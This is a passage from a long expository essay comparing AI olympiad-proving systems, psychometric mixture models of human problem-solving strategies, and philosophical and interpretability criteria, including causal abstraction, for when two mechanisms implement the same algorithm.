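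Lean's library has little support for olympiad geometry, so both systems have a separate geometry program. ByteDance's program applies geometric rules to a diagram until nothing new follows. If that doesn't produce the required fact, a language model suggests an extra point or line and the program applies the rules again.

### Writing the argument in words

In 2025, Google DeepMind switched to an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, say that it explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before giving a final answer. Google trained it on material that included theorem proving, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever leads to success. Google also gave it a collection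 of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about the IMO.

OpenAI entered an experimental language model that reasoned in text for hours. According to the company's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked from the official problem statements without tools or the internet. OpenAI also said that it had used only general-purpose techniques and had not built the model for the IMO. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025) calls this the most impressive part of the result.

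These announcements contain far less detail than the papers on the Lean systems, but they do establish a large difference in how steps are checked. Lean immediately checks whether a proposed step is valid, whereas a model that reasons only in words has to check its own steps.

### The six problems of 2025

All four systems eventually solved problems 1 to 5, and none solved problem 6.

| System | Solved | Problem statements | Time and computing | Who or what checked the proofs |
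|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle | 1–5 | Translated by hand | Many parallel attempts, with retraining | Lean, and a geometry program for problem 2 |
| Seed-Prover | 2–5 by the deadline, 1 after it | Translated by hand | Up to days of search | Lean, and a geometry program for problem 2 |
| Gemini Deep Think | 1–5 | Official wording | Within the contest's time limit | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's model | 1–5 | Official wording | Two sessions of 4.5 hours, without tools | Three former IMO medallists |

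Willison (2025) wrote that the Google and OpenAI models solved the same five problems. Each scored 35 points, and Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) reports that only 26 of the 630 human contestants did better.

The systems therefore produced the same pattern of successes by different methods. The difference is clearest on Problem 2, a geometry problem, which ByteDance's geometry program solved in two seconds by applying rules to a diagram, while Gemini wrote an argument in words. On the other problems the contrast is weaker, because Aristotle also drafts its proofs in words before searching in Lean. The developers describe only the overall procedures, so the language models inside the four systems may be more or less alike than those procedures suggest.

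Six problems are too few for the match to be strong evidence. Problem 6 had a reputation as the hardest, so difficulty alone could explain why all four systems missed it. If all six had been equally hard, the chance of four independent systems that each solved five missing the same one would be 1 in 216. Seed-Prover may not have made a serious attempt at problem 6, since the ByteDance team mention Lean searches only for problems 1, 3, 4 and 5.

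Kappa, the measure of shared errors used for images, is 1 for any two of the systems if Seed-Prover's one proof after the deadline counts. If it doesn't, kappa between Seed-Prover and each of the others is 0.57.

The amount of work each problem took is more informative. The ByteDance team classifies problems 1 and 4 as the easy ones in a typical IMO, but Seed-Prover needed its most intensive setting for both. A lighter setting was enough for problem 5, although it has the same rating as problem 4 on a scale of difficulty for human contestants. Similar figures for Gemini and OpenAI's model would show whether this pattern is specific to proving in Lean or common to AI systems more generally.

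The proofs can also reflect the method. Problem 1 concerns lines through the points of a triangular grid. A typical human proof uses the fact that a line can cross at most two sides of a triangle, which is obvious from a picture but awkward to prove in Lean. Aristotle found an algebraic argument about permutations instead. But on problem 4 its reasoning was much like a person's, because, as the Harmonic Team observe, essentially only one argument works. On such a problem, two systems with different mechanisms may have to use the same proof.

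### Perfect scores in 2026

In July 2026, Huawei and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) reported scores of 100% for their AI systems, according to Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

Huawei entered an agent built specifically for competitions. *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026) reports that the agent converts the problem into a formal representation, reasons through many steps, and goes back to check intermediate results. It can also call other software for symbolic calculation and geometric diagrams. This combines elements of both routes, but a formal representation need not be a Lean statement, so the description doesn't establish that a computer checked the finished proofs.

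Xiaohongshu entered a language model, dots-note-3.0. The journalist Richard Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that it is the lightest of the three models in its family. The company's account suggests that the model produced written arguments, though a language model can also write formal proofs in Lean.

InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) reports that the companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the IMO's organisers graded the solutions. The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42 points.

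There are no errors left to compare, so the olympiad can no longer help distinguish mechanisms this way unless future contests are much harder.

### What the scores leave out

Lean's kernel guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement. A written proof has no such guarantee, and the Harmonic Team argue that checking a complicated one can be almost as hard as creating it. One of Aristotle's drafts for problem 4 confused a sequence that keeps decreasing with one that decreases at some point. The system fixed the error while translating the draft into Lean. Written proofs can still be good enough for expert readers, and IMO graders found Gemini's proofs clear and mostly easy to follow.

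However, Lean can't guarantee that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. One problem in *Euclean* (2026), a study of automatic translation, is to find the length *AP* in a triangle. The Lean version is to prove that *AP* equals √2, so the translation contains the answer. When the researchers gave Aristotle 100 automatically translated geometry problems, it proved 25 and left 19 undecided. The rest were apparently false or badly translated.

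At the 2025 IMO, people translated the problems into Lean for both Lean systems, and language models supplied candidate answers where a problem asked for one. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, a correct translation was a background condition of the Lean systems' ability to solve the problems, whereas Gemini and OpenAI's model could solve them without a translation.

Systems with equal scores can also use very different amounts of computing. Hubert and colleagues measured how AlphaProof's success on past IMO problems outside geometry depended on how much computing it used per problem on Google's TPU chips.

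| Average computing per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

The training before this took about 80,000 TPU-days. Gemini finished within the contest's limit of four and a half hours, but a model that explores many solutions in parallel can use a great deal of computing in that time.

An IMO score also does not show how well a system handles other mathematics. With its largest budget, AlphaProof solved 75.7% of past IMO problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Seed-Prover proved 72 of 85 past problems in algebra and 7 of 14 in combinatorics. It proved only 30 of 100 on a separate combinatorics test, whose problems often introduce new concepts. Seed-Prover also had difficulty with some school competition problems that are fairly easy in words,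 because tasks such as counting the roots of an equation are harder to formalise than to explain.

The Lean approach has also worked outside contests. Aristotle has proved theorems that were missing from Lean's main library and found four false exercises in a textbook by the mathematician Terence Tao. But Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems use a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires new ones. A system that writes in words can introduce a concept without first defining it in Lean, but someone then has to check whether the argument is correct.

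### Combining the routes

Later systems use language models to find arguments and Lean to check them. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to open research problems. Their best agent solved 9 of 353 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A basic agent that alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean also solved the nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

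OpenAI, whose 2025 model worked without tools, has also begun to publish formal proofs. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the October 2026 release of a large set of new results from an internal model, together with Lean versions of proofs. When a result has both a written argument and a Lean proof, mathematicians can read the argument for its ideas and let Lean check each step. They still have to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean is the one in the paper.

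## Human test-takers who use different strategies

The developers of the olympiad systems have described how their systems work. Psychologists who study human test-takers often have only a record of right and wrong answers, and have to infer the methods from that. People with similar scores can use quite different procedures, and psychologists have built statistical models to detect this.

A pupil can work out $4\tfrac{4}{12} - 2\tfrac{7}{12}$ by borrowing one from the 4 and turning it into twelve twelfths, which gives $3\tfrac{16}{12} - 2\tfrac{7}{12} = 1\tfrac{9}{12}$. Another pupil might convert both numbers to improper fractions and get $\tfrac{52}{12} - \tfrac{31}{12} = \tfrac{21}{12}$. Both answers simplify to $1\tfrac{3}{4}$, so a pupil who never learned to borrow can get the same mark as one who always borrows.

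### Different strategies on the same problems

Much of the evidence comes from spatial puzzles. Kyllonen and colleagues (1981), in *Models of Strategy and Strategy-Shifting in Spatial Visualization Performance*, gave 30 male high-school and college students a task with three steps: taking in a figure, mentally constructing a new one and comparing the result with another figure. They fitted mathematical models to each student's response times separately, rather than to the group's average. At every step, different models fitted different students, which suggests that the students used different strategies on the same problems.

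Students' abilities limited their choice of strategy in the first two steps, where only those with a particular profile used the most efficient one. In the comparison step, the choice seemed more casual, though abilities still affected how well the chosen strategy worked.

In *Adaptive reasoning*, Bethell-Fox, Lohman and Snow (1984) recorded people's eye movements as they solved geometric analogies, in which A is to B as C is to one of four options. People typically worked out what the answer should look like and then searched for it among the options. Those who scored lower on fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, looked back and forth between the options more, which is consistent with eliminating implausible answers.

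The same two strategies appear in matrix problems, in which the test-taker picks the piece that completes a grid of patterns. Niebaum and Munakata note in *Matrix Completion Strategies Across Development* that constructing the answer takes more working memory than eliminating options, and that the difference grows as the problems get harder. A person may therefore start a test with one strategy and finish it with the other.

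The closest example of equal scores with different methods is a study by K. S. Macrae, who gave Raven's matrices, a well-known test of this kind, to adults of different ages and educational backgrounds. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987) report in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies* that the groups' total scores did not differ significantly. But people with an academic background were much more likely to describe solving the items step by step, and those with a vocational background were much more likely to describe a holistic method. The step-by-step method also helped more on some types of item than on others. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the groups were equally good, but someone who saw only the totals would not have known that their methods differed.

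### People who switch between items

In some of the best-fitting models in Kyllonen and colleagues' study, students switched strategy frequently, depending on the demands of each item. Later studies have tried to detect such switches as they happen. *Cross-task consistency in strategy use and the relationship with intelligence* describes tests given to 243 Navy recruits, in which it helped to shift attention from one aspect of the items to another as the items got harder. The recruits' reaction times showed where each recruit shifted.

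People also seem to switch strategies in mental rotation tasks, where they judge whether two pictures show the same object from different angles. They usually take longer as the angle increases, and psychologists have taken this as a sign that they turn the object in their minds. Eye movements recorded by Eich, Tomshe and colleagues (2025) in *Cognitive Strategies in the Mental Rotation Task Revealed by Eye Tracking* suggest that people do this when the angle is small, but compare the objects piece by piece when it is large.

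Robert Siegler showed in 1987 how averaging can conceal such variety. Earlier researchers had timed young children on simple sums and found that the average time rose with the smaller of the two numbers. It looked as though children start from the larger number and count up, so that 5 + 3 takes three counts. But when Siegler also asked children how they had solved each sum, they reported counting up on only about a third of them, even though the average times fitted that method. On the rest, they remembered the answer, counted everything from one, broke the sum into easier ones or guessed. The counting-up model predicted times well on the sums where children reported using that method, and poorly on the others.

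### The Rasch model

Exam researchers usually analyse answers with an *item response model*, which estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty. (Land and Bikel used models of this family to find wrong answer keys in AI benchmarks.) In the simplest, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability *θ* and difficulty *b*:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \text{logistic}(\theta - b) = \frac{e^{\theta - b}}{1 + e^{\theta - b}}.$$

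A person whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises that chance to 73%, and two more units raise it to 88%.

Each item has a single difficulty, so if one item is harder than another for one person, it is harder for everyone. The ability estimate therefore depends only on the number of items a person gets right. Two people who each get six right receive the same estimate, even if they got different items right.

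These assumptions are reasonable when everyone uses the same strategy, because an item's difficulty then reflects the number or complexity of its steps. Mislevy and Verhelst cite a calculus test in which each item's difficulty depended on how many times the solver had to apply each of seven rules. If people use different strategies, an item may need many steps by one method and few by another, so no single difficulty value describes it for everyone.

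### Adding hidden groups

A *mixture* Rasch model allows for this by assuming that the test-takers belong to hidden groups, each with its own set of difficulties. If group *g* contains a share $\pi_g$ of the test-takers, then the chance that person *v* gets item *i* right is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_g \pi_g \,\text{logistic}(\theta_{vg} - b_{ig}),$$

where $\theta_{vg}$ is the ability the person would have as a member of that group and $b_{ig}$ is the item's difficulty within it. The Rasch model still holds inside each group.

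Mislevy and Verhelst describe an example from electricity lessons that fits this model. Some students think of current as flowing water, which helps with problems about combining batteries but can mislead them about resistors. Others imagine a crowd squeezing into a stadium through narrow turnstiles, which helps with resistors but doesn't help with batteries.

Suppose half a class uses each analogy, and a test has two battery problems and two resistor problems. Suppose also that every student has an ability of 0, and that each problem has a difficulty of −1.5 for students whose analogy helps with it and 1.5 for the others.

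| | Water group | Crowd group | Whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving a battery problem | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| Chance of solving a resistor problem | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| Average number right out of four | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A one-group Rasch model fitted to the whole class would estimate that all four problems are equally hard. It would predict that an average student has a 50% chance of solving the next battery problem, but no student in the class has that chance. A teacher who relied on the model would have no reason to give the two groups different lessons.

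The combinations of answers still contain information about the two groups. Among students who get exactly two problems right, all six possible pairs should be equally common under a one-group model with equal difficulties, so a third of these students should have solved only the two battery problems or only the two resistor problems. In the mixed class, 83% did. A student who solves both battery problems and neither resistor problem is about 400 times more likely to belong to the water group than to the crowd group, while solving one of each doesn't indicate which group a student belongs to.

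Rost (1990), in *Rasch Models in Latent Classes*, tested this situation on a larger scale. He simulated 1,800 test-takers answering ten items, split into two equal groups, with the order of item difficulty reversed between them. In a one-group analysis, the items looked almost equally difficult, since each had between 879 and 922 correct answers. The two-group model recovered both sets of difficulties, even though it started from random guesses.

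### How researchers estimate the groups

Researchers don't know in advance who belongs to which group, so they have to estimate the difficulties and the memberships together, often with the *EM algorithm* (expectation–maximisation). The algorithm starts with provisional difficulties and group sizes and uses them to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each group. It then re-estimates the difficulties and sizes, counting a person with a 70% chance of being in the water group as 0.7 of a member there and 0.3 of a member in the other group. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

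Mislevy and Verhelst begin with a theory of each strategy and use it to relate an item's difficulty to its visible features. They illustrate this with a rotation test that people can also solve by checking whether the details of the two drawings match. Mental rotation gets harder as the angle increases, and checking details gets harder as the number of details increases. They invented three items whose order of difficulty under one strategy is the reverse of their order under the other.

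| Item | Angle | Details to check | Difficulty if rotating | Difficulty if checking details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Suppose three quarters of people rotate and the rest check details. Someone gets only item 1 wrong, which is the easiest item for people who rotate and the hardest for people who check details. Mislevy and Verhelst calculate that this result raises the probability that the person checked details from 25% to 72%. By the same reasoning, someone who gets only item 3 wrong has the same total score, but about a 98% chance of having rotated.

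Rost's version doesn't require a theory of the strategies. It finds the groups that best fit the answers, and the researcher then interprets them. It also makes no assumption about how ability varies within a group. For people in the same group with the same total score, the Rasch model predicts which items they got right without reference to ability, so Rost estimates the difficulties from those patterns alone. This method can't classify people who get everything right or everything wrong, because their answers would be the same whatever the order of difficulty.

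Adding groups never makes the fit worse, so researchers need a rule for when to stop. Rost used the AIC, a standard criterion that rewards fit and penalises each extra number the model has to estimate. When he fitted three groups to simulated people who all belonged to one, the program produced three sizeable groups, but they reflected random fluctuations, and the test items had almost the same order of difficulty in each. The AIC correctly favoured one group.

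### Two strategies for fractions

De la Torre and Douglas (2008) tested these ideas on pupils' answers to fraction subtraction problems, using data collected by the educational researcher Kikumi Tatsuoka. In *Model Evaluation and Multiple Strategies in Cognitive Diagnosis*, they analysed the answers of 2,144 middle-school pupils to 15 of the problems.

Their models replace a single ability with a list of skills that each pupil either has or lacks. In the example at the start of this section, the borrowing strategy requires basic fraction subtraction, simplifying, separating the whole number from the fraction, and borrowing. The converting strategy requires the first two skills and turning a mixed number into an improper fraction. A pupil with all the skills for an item answers correctly unless they slip, which happens with probability *s*. A pupil who lacks any of them can still guess correctly,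 with probability *g*.

The one-strategy model recognises only borrowing. The two-strategy model counts a pupil as equipped for an item if they have all the skills for at least one method:

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-s)^{\eta}\, g^{\,1-\eta}, \qquad \eta = \max(\eta_{\text{borrow}},\, \eta_{\text{convert}}),$$

where each *η* on the right is 1 if the pupil has every skill for that method and 0 otherwise. For a pupil who can convert but not borrow, a correct answer is a lucky guess on the one-strategy model and ordinary competence on the two-strategy model.

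The two models gave nearly the same estimates for every item except $2 - \tfrac{1}{3}$. For that item, the one-strategy model put the chance of a lucky guess at 17%, and the two-strategy model put it at 6%. Some pupils may have solved the item by converting. But de la Torre and Douglas suggest they had also listed a skill the item doesn't require, which would make some competent pupils look like guessers. Overall, the simpler one-strategy model did better on the BIC, a criterion like the AIC with a heavier penalty for complexity. They regard the difference of 15.4 points as strong evidence in its favour.

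This isn't evidence that all the pupils borrowed. The two-strategy model assumes that both methods are equally prone to slips, and it doesn't estimate which one a pupil used. It can detect a second method only through pupils who have the skills for one method but not the other. If most pupils who could convert could also borrow, the answers would look much the same whichever method they used. In a simulation with two strategies, the one-strategy model still classified pupils' skills reasonably well, but it overestimated guessing on many items because it had no other way to account for the second strategy.

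### Groups that are not strategies

A mixture model can also report groups that don't exist. Suppose everyone uses the same method, but item A separates strong from weak test-takers much more sharply than item B does. A strong test-taker might have a 95% chance of answering A correctly and a 62% chance on B, while a weak one has a 5% chance on A and 38% on B. Item A is then easier than B for strong test-takers but harder for weak ones. The Rasch model doesn't allow the order of difficulty to reverse within a single group, so a mixture of Rasch models may account for the reversal by splitting the test-takers into two groups. Statisticians call such groups *spurious latent classes* because they come from the model's misfit and not from any division among the people.

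Gradual differences in ability can have a similar effect. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch Model* compares the mixture model with one in which different sets of items depend on different abilities, as when half a test is algebra and half is geometry. It proves that the second model is formally equivalent to a mixture with a continuous range of groups, which differ only in how much easier one set of items is than another. If an analyst divides that range into two groups, the two-group model may fit the answers well even though nobody in either group uses an unusual method for algebra.

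Even real groups may differ in something other than strategy. Rost applied his model to a ten-item physics test taken by 869 adults. One group (46%) did relatively well on theoretical items, such as knowing that a perpetual-motion machine would not work, and another (36%) on practical ones, such as drawing a circuit for two lamps. The remaining 18% got everything right or everything wrong. The two groups seem to have known different things, like the two language models that had learned different birth years for Darwin, and they may have reasoned in the same way from what they knew. A simpler model with four groups and no variation in ability within them also had a better AIC, so Rost concluded that the Rasch model did not really fit this test even with two groups.

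Mixture models also need a lot of data. Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people answering four items, 200 of whom guessed at random. The ordinary Rasch model fitted these answers acceptably, although the guessers made its estimates of the items' difficulties too similar. The mixture model recovered the true difficulties and put the share of guessers at 16.4%, close to the actual 16.7%. But it could not identify individual guessers, since only people with no right answers were more likely than not to be guessers. Mislevy and Verhelst think that about fifty items, some very hard, would be enough to tell the groups apart.

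Large samples bring a different problem. Every model is at least slightly wrong, and with enough data even small errors become statistically significant. De la Torre and Douglas found that most of the gaps between their models' predictions and the pupils' answers were significant, and they judged the models by the size of the gaps instead. An analyst who kept adding groups until no gap was significant could end up with many groups that don't correspond to strategies.

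This method is hard to apply to language models. The HuggingFace leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied had plenty of items for classifying each model, but only a few hundred models from which to estimate each item's difficulty within each group. Developers also build many models from other models, so a mixture analysis might sort them by family rather than by strategy.

### Response times, reports and purpose-built items

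The best reply to these objections is evidence beyond right and wrong answers, such as response times, which can separate strategies even when every answer is correct. In the rotation test, a person who turns the object should slow down as the angle grows, and a person who checks details should slow down as the number of details grows. *Resolving Mixtures of Strategies in Spatial Visualization Tasks* (Mislevy, Wingersky and colleagues, 1990) builds a mixture model that uses response times to distinguish mental rotation from a rule-based strategy. There is no reason to expect the predicted pattern of times in a spurious group that arises only from the way items are scored.

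People can also describe how they solved a problem. Mislevy and Verhelst warn that such reports are costly to collect and may be unreliable. A wrong report can also be plausible, as when Claude 3.5 Haiku described its arithmetic as column addition. The reports Siegler collected from children are more convincing because the children's solution times supported them.

Researchers can also write items on which the strategies should produce different answers. Siegler did this with a balance beam, asking children which side would go down. If there are four weights two steps from the centre on the left and two weights three steps out on the right, the left side goes down, because 4 × 2 is more than 2 × 3. A child who compares only the weights gets this right. An older child who has noticed that distance matters, but doesn't know how to combine it with weight, may get it wrong. If the right-hand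 weights are five steps out instead, the right side goes down, and the child who compares only the weights fails. In *Latent-response Rasch models for strategy shifts in problem-solving processes*, Rijkes and Kelderman tested several hypotheses about strategy shifts using the balance-beam answers of 484 Dutch children aged 12 and 13.

A similar item for fractions might be $40\tfrac{4}{12} - 38\tfrac{7}{12}$. Borrowing is hardly any harder than with smaller numbers, but a pupil who converts to improper fractions has to work out $\tfrac{484}{12} - \tfrac{463}{12}$. If some pupils who did well on the smaller numbers become slow and error-prone on items like this, while others with the same earlier score do not, general ability is unlikely to explain the difference.

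Ordinary tests contain few such items. Mislevy and Verhelst point out that test designers try to keep differences between strategies small, because these differences make total scores less reliable. A test meant to identify strategies would make the differences large, and it could even identify people who switch strategies. If its items ran from easy to hard for people who rotate and from hard to easy for people who check details, a person who always chose the better method would find the test easy at first, harder in the middle and easy again at the end.

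## When two mechanisms count as the same algorithm

Mentally rotating an object and comparing its details are plainly different ways to solve a rotation item. It is harder to tell whether two neural networks use different algorithms. Researchers disagree about whether the Clock and the Pizza are two algorithms for modular addition or one, and about whether language models add with heuristics or with a helix. They disagree partly about what the networks do and partly about how much two mechanisms can differ and still count as one algorithm.

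A useful standard for whether two networks use the same algorithm lies somewhere between comparing only their inputs and outputs and comparing their weights. The first comparison treats all perfect adders as the same, while the second treats almost any two as different. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the calculation. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (Yanofsky, 2006) describes the same two extremes for computer programs. If programs are the same whenever they compute the same function, then the sorting methods quicksort and mergesort are one algorithm, but if every difference counts, each program is its own algorithm.

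### Matching the steps

One criterion counts two mechanisms as the same algorithm only if their steps match. The philosopher Owen Flanagan imagined a computer that turns the numbers 1 to 6 into 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It might be calculating (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*, or the same formula with + (2*n* − *n*) in place of the final + *n*. Flanagan was willing to accept either as an explanation of the computer's behaviour. Buller objects in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that the computer would go through different states in the two cases, so the explanations can't both be true.

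Two procedures are *weakly equivalent* if they always give the same output for the same input. They are *strongly equivalent* if, in addition, each intermediate state of one corresponds to exactly one intermediate state of the other, and corresponding states occur in the same order.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made strong equivalence the standard for models of human thought. In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), he points out that what counts as a step depends on which operations a machine can perform directly. A machine that can fetch an item by name needs about as many steps to look it up in a short table as in a long one. If a machine that can only move along a tape imitates this procedure, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of items.

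Nobody knows the brain's basic operations in advance, so Pylyshyn proposes a test that compares how the time or effort required by two procedures changes with the input. Total time doesn't matter, because a faster machine can run the same algorithm. A fixed series of steps can count as a single operation, but a loop can't if the number of repetitions depends on the input. Passing the test is necessary for strong equivalence but not sufficient. Even so, the test is strict enough to distinguish between searching a list from the top and searching it from the bottom, which many theorists would call the same algorithm.

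In *What is Cognitive Science?*, Pylyshyn asks why a pocket calculator might take longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, yet add large numbers as quickly as small ones. The explanation has to describe the calculator's method, whereas an explanation of why its printing is faint would describe its electrical and mechanical parts.

Psychologists have used the same reasoning on people. In a 1966 experiment that Buller describes, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of one to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit had been on it. The time they took to answer rose steadily with the length of the list, so they were apparently checking the digits one by one. But their response time didn't depend on where in the list the digit was, which suggests that they kept checking to the end even after finding it.

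Buller doubts that such timings can decide between algorithms unless each brain always uses the same type of process for a given type of step, though that process could differ between brains. If a brain could carry out the same step in several ways, some slow and some fast, a longer response would not have to mean more steps.

Researchers can't infer a standard transformer's steps from its response time, because the model does the same amount of computing for every one-token answer to a prompt of a given length, whether the sum is easy or hard. They have to look for other signs of difficulty, such as errors or the layer at which a result first appears.

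### Differences that matter, and the grain objection

For Polger and Shapiro, a difference between two systems counts as multiple realization only if it matters to how the systems perform the function they share. Not every step has to match. Running the carrying network on another make of chip or swapping two of its units makes no such difference. Carrying and correcting for rounding do differ in this way, because they are how the two networks compute their totals.

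Applying this standard requires deciding how finely to describe the function and the way each system performs it. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that philosophers have made this decision inconsistently. When Putnam suggested that people and octopuses can both be hungry, he described hunger coarsely, as something that leads an animal to look for food, but described their brains so finely that physical and chemical differences were enough to put them in different states. Describing psychological states more coarsely than brain states makes multiple realization easy to find.

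Bechtel and Mundale expect most cases of different kinds of brain sharing a mental state to disappear if mental states and brain activity are described at the same *grain*, or level of detail. People and octopuses share one kind of hunger and one kind of brain activity if both are described coarsely. In a finer description, their hunger differs as well as their brains, because they look for different foods in different ways.

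Bechtel and Mundale support this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann, who mapped the human cortex in the early twentieth century, compared 55 species and gave the same numbers to areas he thought corresponded. Later researchers learned much of what they know about human vision by studying monkeys. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that this is the wrong sort of evidence. Species that inherited a structure from a common ancestor are likely to use it in similar ways, so the claim should be tested on traits that evolved separately.

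It is also unclear what grain means on the biological side. The Brains blog post *What is "the grain problem"?* notes that vision, colour vision and trichromatic vision form a series from coarse to fine, and asks what the corresponding series of biological parts would be.

Artificial networks raise a further difficulty for Bechtel and Mundale. McGrath and Russin argue that a network shares no anatomy with a brain, so the two could have a "brain area" in common only if brain areas were defined by function alone. The prefrontal cortex, for example, would be whatever handles planning and control. Neurons could then realize it in one system and silicon in another, so multiple realization would reappear at the level of brain areas.

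The grain objection applies to much of the evidence about AI. "Can add" is a coarse description of GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and a finer one that included their errors would distinguish their capabilities as well as their mechanisms. But the objection is weaker for modular addition, because if two networks get every possible sum right, no finer description of their answers can distinguish them. Assigning them different capabilities would require including something besides their answers, such as how high each network scores the wrong ones.

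### Sameness for a purpose

Bechtel and Mundale hold that the right grain for a comparison depends on its purpose. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, come to a similar conclusion about programs. They argue that there is no precise definition of when two programs express the same algorithm, which the logician Richard Shore had asked for.

Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others exactly. One version repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Another, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. For 100 and 8, both give 4, but the first takes two divisions and the second thirteen subtractions. Most mathematicians would call both versions Euclid's algorithm, but they fail Pylyshyn's test because the number of subtractions that replace one division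 depends on the numbers.

Blass and colleagues think people can reasonably disagree about this case, and that the answer depends on what someone wants to do with the algorithm. A programmer may care about its speed or memory use, and a difference in memory that is trivial on a large computer may be decisive on a phone. A mathematician who wants to extend the method from whole numbers to polynomials cares more about the underlying idea that each division leaves a remainder smaller than the divisor.

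Even for one person with one purpose, sameness may not be transitive. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, inserting the papers in each stack one at a time into their proper places, and then merging the stacks. This is mergesort if every stack contains one paper, and insertion sort if a single stack contains them all. A slight change in the size of the stacks hardly seems to change the algorithm, but enough slight changes turn mergesort into insertion sort. A definition that assigned every procedure to exactly one algorithm would have to draw a line somewhere in this series, and no place for it seems better than the places next to it.

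A claim that two networks share an algorithm is incomplete until someone specifies the level of detail for the comparison. Still, not every comparison is arbitrary. Mergesort and insertion sort are different, just as a bald man differs from one with a full head of hair even though no single hair makes the difference.

### Causal abstraction

The most precise standard in current use is *causal abstraction*. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables has the same effects as making the corresponding changes to the network's internal states.

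Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that needs only three variables. The input is two pairs of items, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The algorithm first calculates *L*, whether the left pair matches, and *R*, whether the right pair matches. It then calculates the output *O*, which is "yes" if *L* and *R* are equal.

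| Input | *L* | *R* | *O* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA BC | True | False | No |
| DE FF | False | True | No |
| AA BC, with *L* taken from DE FF | False | False | Yes |

The last row gives a prediction that a researcher can test by running the network on AA BC and overwriting the part of its state that is supposed to hold *L* with the corresponding part from DE FF. If the network uses this algorithm, its answer should change to "yes". Copying the answer from the DE FF run could not produce this change, because both runs originally ended in "no".

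In general, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′, the network *N* and the algorithm *A* should agree after the same exchange:

$$N(x;\ h_L \leftarrow h_L(x')) = A(x;\ L \leftarrow L(x')),$$

where $h_L$ is the part of the network's state that corresponds to *L*. The same must hold for *R*, and for changing both together. Researchers measure the proportion of exchanges for which the two sides agree, which they call *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

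This standard does not depend on how many layers or units a network needs to calculate *L*, so two very different networks can match the same algorithm. One network can also match several algorithms. If it calculates both *L* and *R*, it still matches a less detailed algorithm that calculates *L* and then does everything else in a single step. Two researchers can therefore give different but equally correct descriptions of one network.

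### When every algorithm matches

A network rarely stores a variable such as *L* in a few dedicated units. Researchers therefore use an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's activations into a new set of numbers, some of which stand for *L*. They overwrite the ones that stand for *L*, convert the whole set back into activations and run the rest of the network.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The proof assumes conditions that large networks roughly meet. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep all inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output, and the network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

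The proof works because the map can perform the algorithm's computation itself, so the network doesn't have to calculate the algorithm's variables. If every input produces distinct activations in a layer, the map can recover the inputs from those activations, compute what the algorithm would answer after the exchange, and choose new activations that make the network give that answer.

In experiments, this happened even with networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used small neural networks as flexible maps and trained them on a network with random weights. On the task with two pairs, the match with the three-variable algorithm exceeded 80%.

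They also tested Pythia language models on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Their algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The match was 100% for models with random weights. The largest model, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training.

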